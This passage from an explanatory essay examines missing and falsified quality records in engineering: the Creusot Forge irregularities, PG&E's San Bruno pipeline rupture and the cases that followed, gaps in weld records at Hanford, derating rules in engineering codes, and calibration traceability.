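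*Areva NP’s Creusot Forge Plant*, by the regulator ASN, calls the forge's practices unacceptable regardless of their effect on safety. The Paris prosecutor opened an investigation into suspected falsification.

### What the change of owner did

The irregularities at the forge go back to 1965, about four decades before the sales of 2003 and 2006, and apparently stopped in 2012, when no sale took place. These dates do not fit well with either a buyer ruining a good forge or a buyer being deceived by a bad one. EDF attributed the apparent end of the irregularities to quality control no longer reporting to the production managers from that year, though its executive was cautious because reviewers had not yet read all the files. ASN's chairman told the same hearing that joining Areva had not necessarily changed things at the forge.

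Areva's managers said the practices had existed for decades. René Dumont, who ran the forge under Bolloré, called that slander and accused Areva of covering up its own failings. Tronchet partly supports him, finding that the falsifications with the most serious safety implications all dated from Areva's ownership. The Fessenheim 2 shell and the Gravelines 5 test results both date from that period.

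This does not show that the practice grew worse under Areva. Utilities replace steam generators, so some of the older parts had probably left service by 2016 and could no longer affect a reactor's safety. A fair comparison would need the number of irregularities per hundred parts forged in each year, which neither Tronchet nor the parliamentary hearing gives.

The 2003 sale is more likely to have caused harm, because managers left and manufacturing problems followed. But ASN's letters of 2005 and 2006 were about scrapped parts and deviations seen during inspections. These are manufacturing problems, which are different from keeping two sets of results.

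Frequent changes of owner made the forge's history harder to recover. A public oversight group tried to reconstruct how the Flamanville heads came to be made, but the forge had three owners between 2003 and 2008, offices were in different cities, and staff had moved on. The group ended up using old letters from ASN, the regulator, as its guide, which gave a more usable history of the forge than it could get from the companies.

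The buyer also missed a chance to expose the double records during the 2006 sale. The 430 barred files were just under 5 per cent of the roughly 9,000 that Areva searched. At that rate, an engineer who read 60 files at random, a small task in a €170 million purchase, would have had about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one barred file. The share in 2006 may have been different, because the total includes later files, and the engineer would still have had to ask what the lines meant.

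EDF and ASN also missed the apparent falsifications. EDF had staff permanently at the forge, but they compared the test reports they received with the code and did not check whether the reports were accurate. ASN's *Manufacturing quality at Creusot Forge* (2017) lists 49 inspections at Le Creusot since 2005. ASN's chairman admitted that no one's checks had detected the problem, and said that inspectors would need something close to a court's search powers to find papers that people wanted to hide. He suggested having outside laboratories repeat a sample of tests, which would expose a false result even if the forge had hidden the true one.

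### The second sale

Areva sold the forge as part of its reactor business at the end of 2017, and this time the buyer paid close attention to the files. The sale combined features of an asset sale and a share sale. World Nuclear News' *New NP resurrects Framatome name* explains that Areva's reactor subsidiary moved the business into a new company, New NP, and then sold the shares, 75.5 per cent of them to EDF. Areva kept certain contracts for parts forged at Le Creusot.

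EDF's *Signing of definitive binding agreements for the sale of AREVA NP's activities* presents the deal as following the satisfactory completion of the records review for the contracts New NP was taking over. But according to Nuclear Engineering International, a month later Framatome described only the first stage of the inspection as complete and expected to keep analysing the findings and dealing with deviations until the end of 2018.

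EDF also obtained a guarantee from the parent company, Areva SA, against risks related to the review. The guarantee limited EDF's financial risk from errors in the old files, but New NP, renamed Framatome, still had to answer customers' questions about steel the forge had made under earlier owners. In 2019 NRC inspectors were examining how Framatome had reconciled the files for American forgings, and Westinghouse was evaluating the deviations Framatome had reported to it. Westinghouse's preliminary results raised no safety concerns.

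## What happened when a pipeline company filled gaps with assumptions?

At Creusot, reviewers could catch some false test reports because the forge had kept the true ones. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a utility in northern California, had a wrong entry about a buried gas pipeline and very little to check it against. A sale did not cause this lack of records, because PG&E laid the pipe in 1956 and was still operating it when it burst 54 years later.

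### A seam that was missing from the records

At about 6.11 pm on 9 September 2010, a 30-inch gas pipeline called Line 132 ruptured under a residential area of San Bruno, south of San Francisco. The gas ignited, and the fire killed eight people, destroyed 38 homes and damaged 70. The NTSB's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011) traces the rupture to one of six short pieces of pipe, known as pups. A lengthwise seam on that pup was only partly welded, a flaw that would have been visible in 1956. Five of the six pups did not meet the welding and quality standards of the time.

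According to PG&E's records, there was no seam. They listed seamless pipe, which has no lengthwise weld, of a standard grade called X42.

The flaw grew over the years, and on the day of the accident, electrical work at a terminal in Milpitas raised the pressure in the line. Poor paperwork contributed here too. PG&E used a clearance form to tell control-room staff what a job would affect, but the section for the sequence of operations on this one was blank. The NTSB wrote in its *Safety Recommendation* (2011), a letter to PG&E dated 26 September, that with a proper form the control room might have taken steps to reduce the risk.

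### Where the word "seamless" came from

The NTSB's earlier letter of 3 January, *Safety Recommendation* (2011), notes that the word "seamless" was on both the alignment sheets and the as-built drawings, which should show what a crew actually installed. Duller and North (2012), two British records consultants whom the state regulator hired, explain in *Records Management within the Gas Transmission Division of Pacific Gas and Electric* that PG&E derived its digital data from paper files, so a mistake on paper could also spread to its database.

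The drawings and the sheets contained the same error, most likely because staff had copied one from the other. Only a document with a separate origin, such as the steel mill's test report on the pipe the crew used, could have exposed it.

PG&E's records named Consolidated Western Steel Corporation as the pipe's manufacturer, but investigators could not confirm who had made some of the pieces. Almost a year after the accident, PG&E still had no records showing where it got the pipe. Deborah Hersman, who chaired the NTSB, called this "one of the biggest difficulties for our investigators", according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Origin of Faulty Pipe Still Unknown* (2011).

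In the laboratory, investigators found that some of the pieces were only about four feet long, and that some seams were welded from one side and others from both. They could see the flaw and work out how the pipe had failed, but they couldn't tell from the metal why somebody had put these pieces into a transmission line. The NTSB could say only that people had overlooked or ignored the standards.

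The pups may have been salvaged pipe. Felts (2012) looked into the reuse of old pipe on this segment in 1956 in *Revised Report and Testimony of Margaret Felts*, written for the same regulator. According to Duller and North (2012), in *Rebuttal Testimony of Paul Duller and Alison North*, PG&E did not know where in its transmission system it had put reused pipe. If a crew did take the pups from an older job, any mill records would be in that job's file, and the 1956 file would not necessarily have mentioned it.

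### A pressure limit taken from past use

PG&E gave Line 132's maximum allowable operating pressure as 400 pounds per square inch (psi). Operators usually prove such a limit with a hydrostatic test, filling the pipe with water and raising the pressure to 125 per cent of the limit, or 500 psi for this line. PG&E had not tested the line to that pressure.

It relied instead on an exemption, known as the grandfather clause, in the 1970 federal safety rules. Amy Yip-Kikugawa, the administrative law judge in the state's case about PG&E's records, describes the clause in *Modified Presiding Officer's Decision* (2015). The clause let an operator run an existing line at the highest pressure the line had actually reached during a set five-year period, provided the line was in satisfactory condition, considering its operating and maintenance history.

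Past use is much weaker evidence than a test. If a line has carried 400 psi without bursting, it was strong enough on those days, but nobody knows by how much. A test at 500 psi shows that the pipe has spare strength, some of which is there to cover a crack that grows later. The clause also depended on records more than it seemed to, because an operator that has lost a line's history can't easily judge whether its condition is satisfactory. PG&E concluded the opposite, and one of its witnesses argued that an operator could have destroyed its records from before 1970 because the clause did not require them.

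The NTSB said the exemptions from testing contributed to the accident and that a pressure test would probably have revealed the defects. It wanted the federal regulator to delete the clause and have every older gas transmission line tested.

PG&E also assumed that known manufacturing defects on Line 132 would not grow. The NTSB objected that only a pressure test could justify this. There had been warnings. IBEW 1245's *Feds Question Transmission Safety* (2011), from a union local's website, reports that a small survey during the line's construction in 1948 found four seam welds bad enough to reject. In 1988 a flawed seam caused a leak nine miles south of the later blast, but PG&E listed the cause as unknown. If PG&E had recorded the seam as the cause, an engineer assessing Line 132 would have had a reason to look harder at its other seams.

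### The search for the files

The phrase "traceable, verifiable and complete" comes from the NTSB's letter to PG&E of January 2011. The NTSB urgently told PG&E to find records meeting that standard for the design, construction, inspection and testing of its gas transmission lines in populated areas, wherever no earlier hydrostatic test had established the pressure limit. PG&E was then to calculate each line's limit from its weakest part, and to test any line whose records were not good enough. The NTSB preferred records where they existed because a crew has to shut a line down to test it.

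The letter did not define the three words. PHMSA, the federal pipeline regulator, used them in its own bulletin a week later but did not publish its definitions until May 2012, so for 16 months PG&E searched its files without a definition of the standard its records had to meet.

The NTSB also told PG&E to look for records outside the company. It cited the 2007 collapse of a motorway bridge in Minneapolis, after which investigators got critical design records from a retired engineer who had kept them himself. It thought former PG&E employees and contractors might have similar papers.

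The search covered more than 1,800 miles of pipeline. The state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, complained that PG&E's first response seemed merely to justify limits based on past pressure, according to ENR's *PG&E and Utilities Agency Spar Over San Bruno Papers*. PG&E later said that it had verified the limits on 1,600 miles, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. If all of those miles were among the 1,800, that is almost nine-tenths. This figure doesn't measure how many miles had good original records, because a company can also verify a limit with a new test.

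Duller and North examined how the files had got into this state. PG&E kept the papers for each construction job in job folders, and the consultants used the company's catalogue to work out where the folders had been before the search. They counted 12,446 jobs with folders in two locations, 1,711 in three and 351 in four or more, including one with folders in ten. PG&E had no reliable way to track where its records were, and it had lost or accidentally destroyed some important series of them, including pipeline history files.

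A second set of folders can protect records against fire and flood, but only if somebody knows that both sets exist and which is correct. PG&E had no complete master set, so a clerk entering data from one folder could not know whether another folder contradicted it.

The consultants gave the division an average score of 1.2 out of 5 on a general scale for business records, where 3 is the minimum for meeting legal requirements. They wrote that the record-keeping was "in a mess and had been for years". The score deserves less weight than the counts because the consultants were working for the side prosecuting PG&E and the scale was not written for pipelines. PG&E wanted its customers to pay $222.8 million for a programme to improve its records, but the consultants called the cost excessive.

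PG&E accepted that its records needed work. In a statement, PG&E (2012) said it was overhauling its records system and had hired the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers to assess it.

PG&E also had a gap in its records for the local network that supplies streets and houses. Its executives admitted at a hearing that nobody could find the original paper records of gas-line repairs from 1979 to 1991 in the De Anza division, which includes Palo Alto and Mountain View. Van Derbeken's *PG&E Can't Find Original Records For South Bay Gas Lines* called it the largest such gap to emerge since San Bruno. The company said that no accident could be definitively tied to the missing originals, but its own investigators concluded that the missing records were a likely factor in a July 2013 incident in Mountain View, when workers damaged a gas line.

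In August 2016 the California Public Utilities Commission fined PG&E over the records of this local network (*CPUC Increases PG&E Penalty to $25.6 Million*, 2016). That penalty was separate from the one for San Bruno.

### The penalty and the trial

Yip-Kikugawa's draft decision of March 2015 found 33 violations in the transmission system's records, totaling 350,189 days, or about 959 years. The total is that high because many of the violations continued for years at the same time.

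PG&E objected to counting violations by the day. It argued that a company can rarely recreate a lost record, so the violation would never end, and a single leak repair record lost in 1930 could cost it between $14.6 million and $150 million. The judge replied that the violation was the lack of information about the pipe, which PG&E could restore by testing. Her answer works well for strength, since a new test can show whether a pipe holds pressure today, but less well for repair history, since no test can show what a crew found in 1930.

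The commission set a single penalty of $1.6 billion for this case and two related ones. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks corporate penalties, lists $850 million for pipeline safety improvements, $400 million in credits on customers' bills, a $300 million fine and about $50 million for other remedies. The breakdown has no separate amount for bad records. PG&E's chief executive said he did not expect to appeal, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *California PUC fines PG&E record $1.4 billion for pipeline violations*.

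In the criminal case, however, a federal jury acquitted PG&E on 9 August 2016 of all six counts of deliberately failing to keep proper records of pipeline tests and repairs (Egelko, 2016, *PG&E Convicted Of Obstructing Blast Probe, Breaking Safety Laws*). Each of those counts concerned a single pipeline, and two concerned Line 132, according to SFBay's *PG&E convicted of safety violations in San Bruno explosion*.

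The jury convicted the company on six other counts, five of them for knowingly failing to inspect and test its lines for dangers. The sixth was for obstruction, because PG&E had misled federal investigators about the standard it used to identify high-risk pipelines, according to GBH's *Utility Giant PG&E Convicted of Violating Gas Pipeline Safety Laws* (2016). The maximum fine was $3 million. Prosecutors had sought up to $562 million but dropped that request shortly before the verdict, according to Courthouse News' *PG&E Guilty on Charges Stemming From 2010 Blast*.

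The jury, then, did not convict PG&E of bad record-keeping. The Department of Justice's *PG&E Ordered to Develop Compliance and Ethics Program* makes this less clear by stating that the trial evidence showed a wilful failure to address record-keeping deficiencies. The acquittals don't show that the files were in order, since the jury had to decide whether PG&E had neglected them deliberately. One of the convictions was for a closely related failure to gather the information needed to evaluate threats to a line, according to ABC News' *California Utility Guilty Of Obstructing Investigators* (2016).

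### Would a correct entry have changed anything?

In February 2011 the California Public Utilities Commission asked PG&E to describe what would have happened if its records had shown the seam and all its other records of the pipe from 1955 to 2010 had been complete and quick to retrieve. PG&E replied in April. It admitted that the entry was wrong, but said that a correct one would not have changed how it managed the line and so would not have led it to the defect, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Error in Pacific Gas & Electric records didn't affect inspection*.

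This is quite believable as a prediction of what PG&E would have done. The NTSB found that the company had left known seam cracks on Line 132 out of its assessment and had chosen an inspection method that could not detect seam defects. If it ignored seams it knew about, learning of one more would probably have made no difference. A corrected entry might not have lowered the pressure limit either, because the limit was based on past use. But anyone who makes this defence is admitting that PG&E's inspection programme was too poor to benefit from accurate data.

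The reply also addressed only part of the commission's question. Changing "seamless" to "welded" would have put the segment in the same class as much ordinary pipe. A complete and accurate file would have shown short pieces of uncertain origin, with different kinds of seam and no evidence that anyone had inspected them. An engineer who read that seems much less likely to have left the line alone.

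How much blame the wrong entry deserves therefore depends on what one assumes the record would have said instead. The NTSB gave the probable cause as poor quality control in 1956 and an inadequate programme for finding defects later. It did not list the entry itself as a cause, although it counted incomplete and inaccurate data among that programme's faults.

### Was the standard new?

PG&E also argued that "traceable, verifiable and complete" was a new requirement and that it was unfair to judge its earlier record-keeping by that standard. Yip-Kikugawa agreed that the wording was new but held that the duty already existed. She pointed out that PHMSA had "reminded" operators in its first bulletin to use reliable records, which implied that they were already required to do so. In her view, the phrase meant only that records must be readily available and trustworthy.

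The older rules are better evidence that the requirement already existed than the word "reminded", since a regulator can call a new demand a reminder. An industry code called for operators to keep pressure test records for the useful life of a pipeline. Operators in California followed it voluntarily until July 1961, when the state made it compulsory. Federal rules added further requirements in 1970.

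PG&E has the stronger case on "verifiable". The old code required companies to keep test records for life, but it did not obviously require a second, separate document to confirm each one. A company that kept one honest sheet for each test could reasonably feel that the rules had changed. This argument doesn't help PG&E with the failed segment, because its records there described the wrong kind of pipe. The argument also concerns punishment rather than safety. Records that met the rules of 1956 don't make a pipe stronger, so an operator setting a pressure limit today needs the better evidence whether or not anyone was at fault.

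PG&E had also long known that its records were unreliable. In 1981 the company took 9 hours and 10 minutes to stop a gas leak in San Francisco because inaccurate records kept its crew from finding an emergency valve. The judge found that PG&E knew of deficiencies in its gas records by 1984 at the latest. In 1986, 24 years before the rupture, the engineering firm Bechtel warned the company that missing pipeline data was making it harder to judge which lines were at risk, and advised more research to fill the gaps.

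## What is a safety claim worth when its record is missing?

PG&E assumed that the known defects in Line 132 would stay small, but had no test to show it. A critic can make the opposite mistake and assume that a weld without a test record is a bad weld. Losing the test film doesn't change the steel, but it leaves the owner unable to show that the weld is safe, and this may be permanent if nobody can reach the weld again.

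An engineer who calls weld 14 unsafe should be able to point to a crack in it, or at least to a high rate of cracks in similar welds. She can say that nobody can show it is safe if she has searched the files thoroughly and found no film of it. An owner has to repair or replace an unsafe weld, but a sound weld with no film may need only a new test or a lower operating limit.

### Who has to prove it?

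Whoever has the burden of proof loses if the evidence is missing. In US reactor licensing, the applicant has that burden but doesn't have to argue every point from first principles. *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, a law journal article, explains that compliance with the regulations creates a presumption of reasonable assurance, which lasts until somebody shows circumstances that cast doubt on it. An owner uses records to show that it complied. Without them, it may lose the presumption and have to prove directly that, for example, a weld is sound.

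It makes sense to put the burden of proof on the owner, who chose the builder, kept the files, earns the income and is often the only one with access to the equipment. If gaps counted in the owner's favour, a factory with a failing test result, as Creusot Forge had, would do better to lose the result than to report it. But old equipment nearly always has some gaps in its records, and a regulator who shut down every plant with an incomplete file would close many sound ones. So the owner should have to provide enough evidence to justify the risk, but not a perfect file.

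The burden of proof also depends on the claim. At PG&E's trial, prosecutors had to prove that the company had deliberately neglected its records. The jury acquitted it on those counts, but the company still had to show that its pipes could hold their pressure.

An owner can sometimes meet the burden of proof for parts it can no longer reach. At the Callaway reactor in Missouri, builders set steel plates into the concrete to support pipes, cables and ducts. Studs welded to the plates anchored them in the concrete. According to the NRC staff, 480 plates were already in place when an inspector noticed that some plates had machine-welded studs that nobody had bend-tested. The welding code required the test wherever the weld did not go all the way round the stud. The company stopped installing plates and reinspected all the unused ones, and 0.08 per cent of the machine-welded studs failed.

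This is good evidence about the plates in the concrete if the same workers and machines made both groups, but much weaker evidence if a different crew made the early plates. A licensing board ruled for the NRC staff in the wider dispute over construction defects at Callaway, and an appeal board upheld the decision in 1983, as Cunningham reported in *Appeal Board Decision in Callaway*.

### Seven vessels at Hanford

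The tank with weld 14 is imaginary, but the US Department of Energy has had the same problem with real vessels. At Hanford, the contractor Bechtel National is building a plant to turn radioactive waste into glass. Some of the processing vessels are in "black cells", sealed rooms that nobody will be able to enter once the plant is running, so they must last for the plant's 40-year design life without inspection or repair.

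In June 2010 the department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, received an allegation that nobody could trace the vessels' quality records to the work done on them. The Inspector General's resulting audit, *The Department of Energy's $12.2 Billion Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2012), confirmed the allegation.

Before the audit began, department staff had checked one vessel from each of five suppliers and found that the one from Harris Thermal Transfer Products lacked a weld-test record and a weld map. Bechtel then looked at 3 of the 17 vessels Harris had supplied, found no more missing test records and called the gap an isolated incident. This was weak evidence, because if 4 of the 17 vessels had gaps, a random sample of three would miss all four about 42 per cent of the time. Bechtel also found that all 17 vessels, 12 of them in black cells, lacked weld maps.

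The auditors examined seven vessels that they had picked for risk, so their results can't be extended to the whole plant. Two of the seven lacked weld-test records. For six, the records did not fully connect the welding materials, procedures, welders and tests to the right parts of the vessel. The auditors also found no tests confirming that two components and two welds were made of the right metal.

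One of the two vessels without complete weld tests came from Joseph Oat Corporation. It lacked records for the welds of its top and bottom heads, and department staff later found that a record for one of its nozzles was missing too. Bechtel asked for the records, but Joseph Oat had not kept them, although its own quality programme required it to. Another company had made the heads and had discarded its test records because the retention period in the design code had expired, even though the vessel had not yet begun its 40 years of service.

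Bechtel had two chances to notice these gaps when it bought the vessels. Its inspectors at the suppliers' workshops approved incomplete packages of records. When the vessels arrived, Bechtel's staff looked for dirt and damage but checked only that the paperwork had the expected number of pages.

Two suppliers had also tested some welds with ultrasound instead of radiography without getting the required approval. Ultrasound is the better method for some shapes and thicknesses, but here it left no film for a second person to examine, and none of Bechtel's 16 inspectors was qualified to interpret weld tests. The department's managers replied that the rules required only the person doing the test to be qualified. The auditors agreed that this was technically correct but thought the practice unwise for vessels that nobody could repair.

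The auditors concluded that the missing records made it harder for the department to show that the plant could begin operating, but they did not call the vessels unsafe.

### Ten welds out of 2,000

Bechtel spokesman Todd Nelson said the company could not find test records for 10 out of 2,000 welds in two mixing tanks, according to Crosscut's *New doubts about Hanford tanks' safety* (2012). He said that this "would be good under any other circumstances". Tom Carpenter, an attorney with the watchdog group Hanford Challenge, answered that nobody can assume the builders followed the procedures if the records are missing.

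The auditors accepted that the percentage was small but were still troubled, because the failure of one weld could make a whole vessel unusable.

The rates in the following example are assumptions, not measurements from Hanford. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of newly finished welds have a serious defect, which is close to the failure rate for the studs at Callaway. Suppose also that testing catches 99 per cent of these defects and that welders repair every one it catches.

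A tested weld then has a 0.001 × 0.01 chance of still being defective, or 1 in 100,000. For 1,990 tested welds, the chance of at least one remaining defect is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,990, or about 2.0 per cent. An untested weld has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being defective, so the chance of at least one defect among ten untested welds is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1.0 per cent. The ten untested welds are 0.5 per cent of the total but account for a third of the risk.

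Bechtel's percentage is misleading because it counts every weld equally, and in this example an untested weld is 100 times as likely to be defective as a tested one. The ten untested welds' one-third share of the risk doesn't depend much on the assumed defect rate, since doubling the rate roughly doubles the risk in both groups. But their share rises sharply as testing improves. If tests caught only 90 per cent of defects, the ten welds would carry about 5 per cent of the risk, and if they caught 99.9 per cent, about 83 per cent.

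But Bechtel had lost records, which doesn't mean that nobody did the tests. The risk falls quickly as it becomes more likely that they took place:

| Chance that each missing test was done | Chance of a defect among the ten welds | Their share of the total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 33% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 20% |
| 90% | 0.11% | 5% |
| 99% | 0.02% | 1% |

Nelson's reply is reasonable if the tests almost certainly took place. An owner who wants to use the bottom row needs some indirect evidence that they did.

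Many defective welds last for decades without leaking. Suppose that one defect in ten would cause a leak within 40 years and that a leak would cost $1 billion. Ten untested welds would then add an expected cost of about $1 million, which is much more than the price of ten radiographs taken while people can still get to the welds. The comparison hardly matters after the cell closes, because nobody can take the radiographs then.

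Nelson's figure also covered only missing weld tests, not test records that exist but that nobody can match to a weld. If missing maps left 100 welds without a usable record, and nobody had actually tested them, the chance of at least one defect among them would be about 9.5 per cent. The true number of such welds at Hanford may be far lower, but the ten in Bechtel's reply aren't enough to establish it.

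### Carelessness and floods

How the records were lost affects how likely it is that the tests were done. If a flood destroyed ten films that were certainly in the records room, somebody had tested all ten welds, and the chance that any of them still has a defect is still only about 0.01 per cent.

Now suppose that 40 of the 2,000 welds came from careless shifts. One in ten of those welds has no record because nobody tested it. The other 1,960 welds were all tested, but clerks later misfiled six of the records. Ten records are again missing, four of them from careless shifts. A weld with no record therefore has a 40 per cent chance of coming from a careless shift, compared with 2 per cent for a weld picked at random.

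Careless shifts probably also make worse welds. If their defect rate is 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the four untested welds have about a 4 per cent chance of including a defect. That is twice the risk from all the tested welds in the first example and about 400 times the risk after the flood, though ten films are missing in both cases.

Some evidence suggests that poor records and poor work have common causes. An NRC study of major quality problems in reactor construction traced them to managers who could not control all aspects of a project, partly because some teams had never built a nuclear plant. Such managers may well lose control of both the welding and the records. But poor records don't always mean poor work, because good welders may rely on a clerk who files badly.

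Carelessness should also lower confidence in the records that survive. In the first example, the 1,990 tested welds carried a 2.0 per cent risk because testing caught 99 per cent of defects. If careless examiners caught only 90 per cent, the risk would rise to about 18 per cent. The examiners' competence can therefore matter much more than ten missing sheets. This is the strongest reason to care about the qualifications of Bechtel's inspectors, although the suppliers' own examiners may have been fully qualified and done the tests well.

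The evidence from Hanford is mixed. The company that made the heads for Joseph Oat discarded its records on a schedule, regardless of what they showed, so it probably did the tests. But Bechtel had also had trouble with the inspections themselves. The Department of Energy's *Preliminary Notice of Violation and Proposed Civil Penalty* (2006) reports that in January 2004 Bechtel was found to have installed a black cell vessel that did not meet the requirement to inspect the full thickness of the welds holding in the waste. About 70 more vessels, in fabrication or on order, did not meet it either.

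Bechtel presumably still had time to correct the inspections of many of those 70 vessels. But anyone who later found a gap in the files had a specific reason to ask whether the test was done. In December 2008, the Department of Energy issued another notice, *Preliminary Notice of Violation, Bechtel National, Inc* (2008), over the fabrication and purchase of black cell piping.

### Hanford since the audit

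Nelson told Crosscut that before the plant started operating, Bechtel would call in the suppliers to verify any work whose records were still missing. In November 2011, the department had approved a plan that included a review of the quality documents for the vessels Bechtel had received.

Getting help from suppliers became harder as the years passed. Schneidmiller reported in *DOE Office Assesses Hanford Vit Plant Construction* (2015) that in December 2015 Bechtel was still finding faults in equipment that had reached the site five to ten years earlier, and that some of the manufacturers had gone out of business.

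A later search for steel records went much better. Bechtel had 22,671 structural steel members that needed mill test reports, which give the results of the steel's strength and chemical tests. At first it could not retrieve the reports for 6,923 members (about 31 per cent). *Assessment of the Hanford Site Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant Construction Quality* (2018), by the department's Office of Enterprise Assessments, describes how Bechtel found reports for all but 714 members by searching old emails from the two fabricators. The fabricators then supplied more reports, which left 97 members with only a supplier's certificate of compliance.

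Nearly all the missing records for this steel turned out to be in the wrong place. That is encouraging, but it is little evidence about the vessels, because Bechtel had already asked Joseph Oat for the weld tests and learned that they were gone. The department also kept the burden of proof on Bechtel. When the company wanted to accept 81 steel angles that had no mill reports after testing the hardness of just one, department staff refused, and Bechtel tested 22 more.

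In 2016 the contractors Bechtel and URS agreed to pay $125 million to settle allegations that they had knowingly charged the government for deficient goods and services at the plant. The settlement also covered alleged illegal lobbying, and the companies denied any wrongdoing, according to *BNI and URS to Pay $125 Million Resolving Alleged False Claims*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Washington. Because they settled, no court decided whether the goods were deficient, and the payment is not evidence that any particular weld is bad.

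The Department of Energy has continued to defend the safety of equipment when auditors question its documentation. *Department of Energy's Quality Assurance* (2019), a report by the department's Office of Inspector General, concerned ordinary commercial parts that contractors approve for safety uses. The department responded that it "firmly stands behind the safety" of the parts, according to King (2019). The parts may be safe, but the department's confidence does not replace the evidence that the approval process was meant to produce.

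Nobody yet knows from experience whether the black cell vessels are sound. Most of those that Bechtel had installed by 2012 were in the Pretreatment Facility, where technical problems have stalled work since that year. GAO's *Hanford Cleanup* (2024) reports that the department and its regulators proposed in a 2024 agreement to treat the waste without that building, and that the department estimated finishing it would cost another $9 billion. The High-Level Waste Facility, which also has black cells, is still under construction, and Bechtel is working towards a 90 per cent complete design, according to Hanford Vit Plant.

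The plant began making glass in October 2025, but only from the least radioactive waste, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Feds say they have way to clean up nuclear waste site faster*. So its operation so far doesn't test the vessels meant for the most radioactive waste. The delay's one advantage is that people can still enter the cells and examine the welds.

Bechtel would have to follow up any gaps it found, which it still has trouble doing. The Department of Energy's *Independent Assessment of the Management of Safety Issues at the Hanford Site* (2026) found that the company's system did not fully capture the problems outside assessors had identified. For instance, assessors had reported in 2024 that staff could not always hear emergency alarms and announcements, and the company had taken no action.

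### How engineering codes put a price on ignorance

An owner doesn't always have to choose between trusting a missing record and scrapping the equipment. It can run the equipment at a lower limit because it cannot show the full strength, which engineers call *derating*. US gas pipeline rules turn this into arithmetic. They set the design pressure of steel pipe with the formula

P = (2St/D) × F × E × T

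The first part comes from simple mechanics. In a one-inch length of pipe, gas at pressure P pushes the two half-circles of the pipe apart with a force of P × D, where D is the pipe's diameter. Two strips of wall, each of thickness t, hold the halves together. If the steel starts to stretch permanently at a stress of S, the strips can resist a force of 2St, so the pipe reaches its limit when P = 2St/D.

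The other terms adjust that limit. F is a safety factor that is smaller where more people live nearby, E accounts for the type of lengthwise seam, and T accounts for high temperatures. E and T are both 1 for a pipe with a good seam at ordinary temperatures.

For a pipe 30 inches across with a wall 0.375 inches thick, made of steel with a strength of 52,000 psi, the formula gives 2 × 52,000 × 0.375 / 30 = 1,300 psi. In a suburb where F is 0.5, the operator may design for half of that, 650 psi, if it has the records.

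Now suppose the operator has lost the records. If it doesn't know the strength of the steel, it must assume 24,000 psi, which is slightly below the weakest standard grade of line pipe. That alone reduces the limit to 300 psi. If it also doesn't know what kind of seam the pipe has, E falls to 0.8 and the limit to 240 psi. The limit is now 63 per cent lower than it was with the records, although the pipe is just as strong.

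These default values give the operator a reason to look after its files and let it work out how much a search or a new test is worth. They work less well where a rule lets the operator avoid them. The grandfather clause, for example, let PG&E base the limit on Line 132 on past pressure instead of this formula. The defaults also don't cover everything an operator might not know. An E of 0.8 allows for a seam of unknown type, but the San Bruno seam had a worse problem because it was only partly welded.

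The American code for pressure vessels, which applies to the Hanford vessels, makes a similar allowance for radiography. For a butt weld made from both sides, designers can count on full strength if an examiner radiographs the whole weld, 85 per cent if the examiner spot-checks it, and 70 per cent if nobody radiographs it. If weld 14 were the weakest part of a vessel rated at 100 psi, and the owner treated the weld with the lost film as never radiographed, the owner would lower the limit to 70 psi.

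This would help less at Hanford, where the dangers include both high pressure and waste that can wear away or corrode the metal over decades. Weapons Complex Monitor's *Design Review Finds Vulnerabilities At a Number of Facility Systems* reports that Bechtel assessed the risk of such damage for all the black cell piping and vessels, found fewer than a dozen of concern, and said that changes to the design or operation would reduce the risk. Such changes can slow the damage, but they can't show whether a weld had a cavity to begin with.

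Engineers who assess whether old buildings can withstand earthquakes must work with missing drawings and unknown materials. The 2005 edition of Eurocode 8, the European standard, requires them to divide the measured strength of a material by 1.00 if they know the building thoroughly, by 1.20 if they know it fairly well, and by 1.35 if their knowledge is limited, which leaves about 74 per cent of the measured strength. Under the American standard, ASCE 41, they multiply a component's strength by a knowledge factor that can be as low as 0.75.

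These reductions are smaller than the pipeline operator's loss of 63 per cent, but the two methods start from different numbers. The pipeline rule replaces the unknown strength with a very low value. The building engineer usually estimates the strength from a few samples of the building's concrete or steel, or from typical values for the period, and then reduces that estimate. If the estimate is too high, a factor of 0.75 may not be enough to correct it.

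A pipeline operator can also lower the pressure while it looks for better evidence, but a building's owner can't limit the force of an earthquake. If the reduced strength assumed for the building is too low, the owner may have to reinforce it, restrict its use or pay for more samples, even though the original drawings might have shown that it was strong enough.

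## What does a lost calibration record do to past measurements?

When a workshop loses a calibration record, nobody knows whether the numbers on its inspection sheets are right, even if every sheet is still in its folder. By contrast, an owner who lowers a pressure limit knows which pipe lacks a record. The densitometer that checked hundreds of films posed the same problem as the workshop's lost record, but a factory gauge can measure thousands of parts between calibrations.

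### From the national standard to the part

Suppose a factory makes valve bodies whose walls must be at least 10 mm thick. An inspector measures each wall with an ultrasonic gauge, which times an echo through the steel and converts the time into a thickness. The factory trusts the gauge because a technician checked it against a steel test block of known thickness. A reference laboratory had measured the block against its own gauge blocks, and the national measurement institute had measured those gauge blocks against the national standard of length.

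Each comparison adds uncertainty. The errors are mostly independent and partly cancel, so laboratories combine the uncertainties by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The figures below are invented and are in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre).

| Step | Uncertainty added | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| National standard of length | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Reference laboratory's gauge blocks | 0.1 | 0.1 |
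| Factory's steel test block | 2 | 2 |
| Ultrasonic gauge | 20 | 20 |
| Wall of the valve body | 50 | 54 |

The certificate for the laboratory's blocks is worth keeping even though the last step accounts for nearly all of the total uncertainty, because it is the evidence that the blocks' uncertainty is 0.1 micrometres and not 100. An error in the blocks would also pass to every gauge that depends on them. With 50 gauges each measuring 100 parts a month, it would affect 5,000 parts a month. An error in a grader model, an AI model used to score another model's answers, can spread in the same way.

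NRC inspectors check this arithmetic. At a Georgia laboratory that calibrates instruments for nuclear plants, they looked at whether the stated uncertainty included errors from both the laboratory's own standards and the calibration process. They found no significant problems, according to the NRC's *Vendor Inspection Report of Applied Testing Services, Inc* (2019).

### Before and after adjustment

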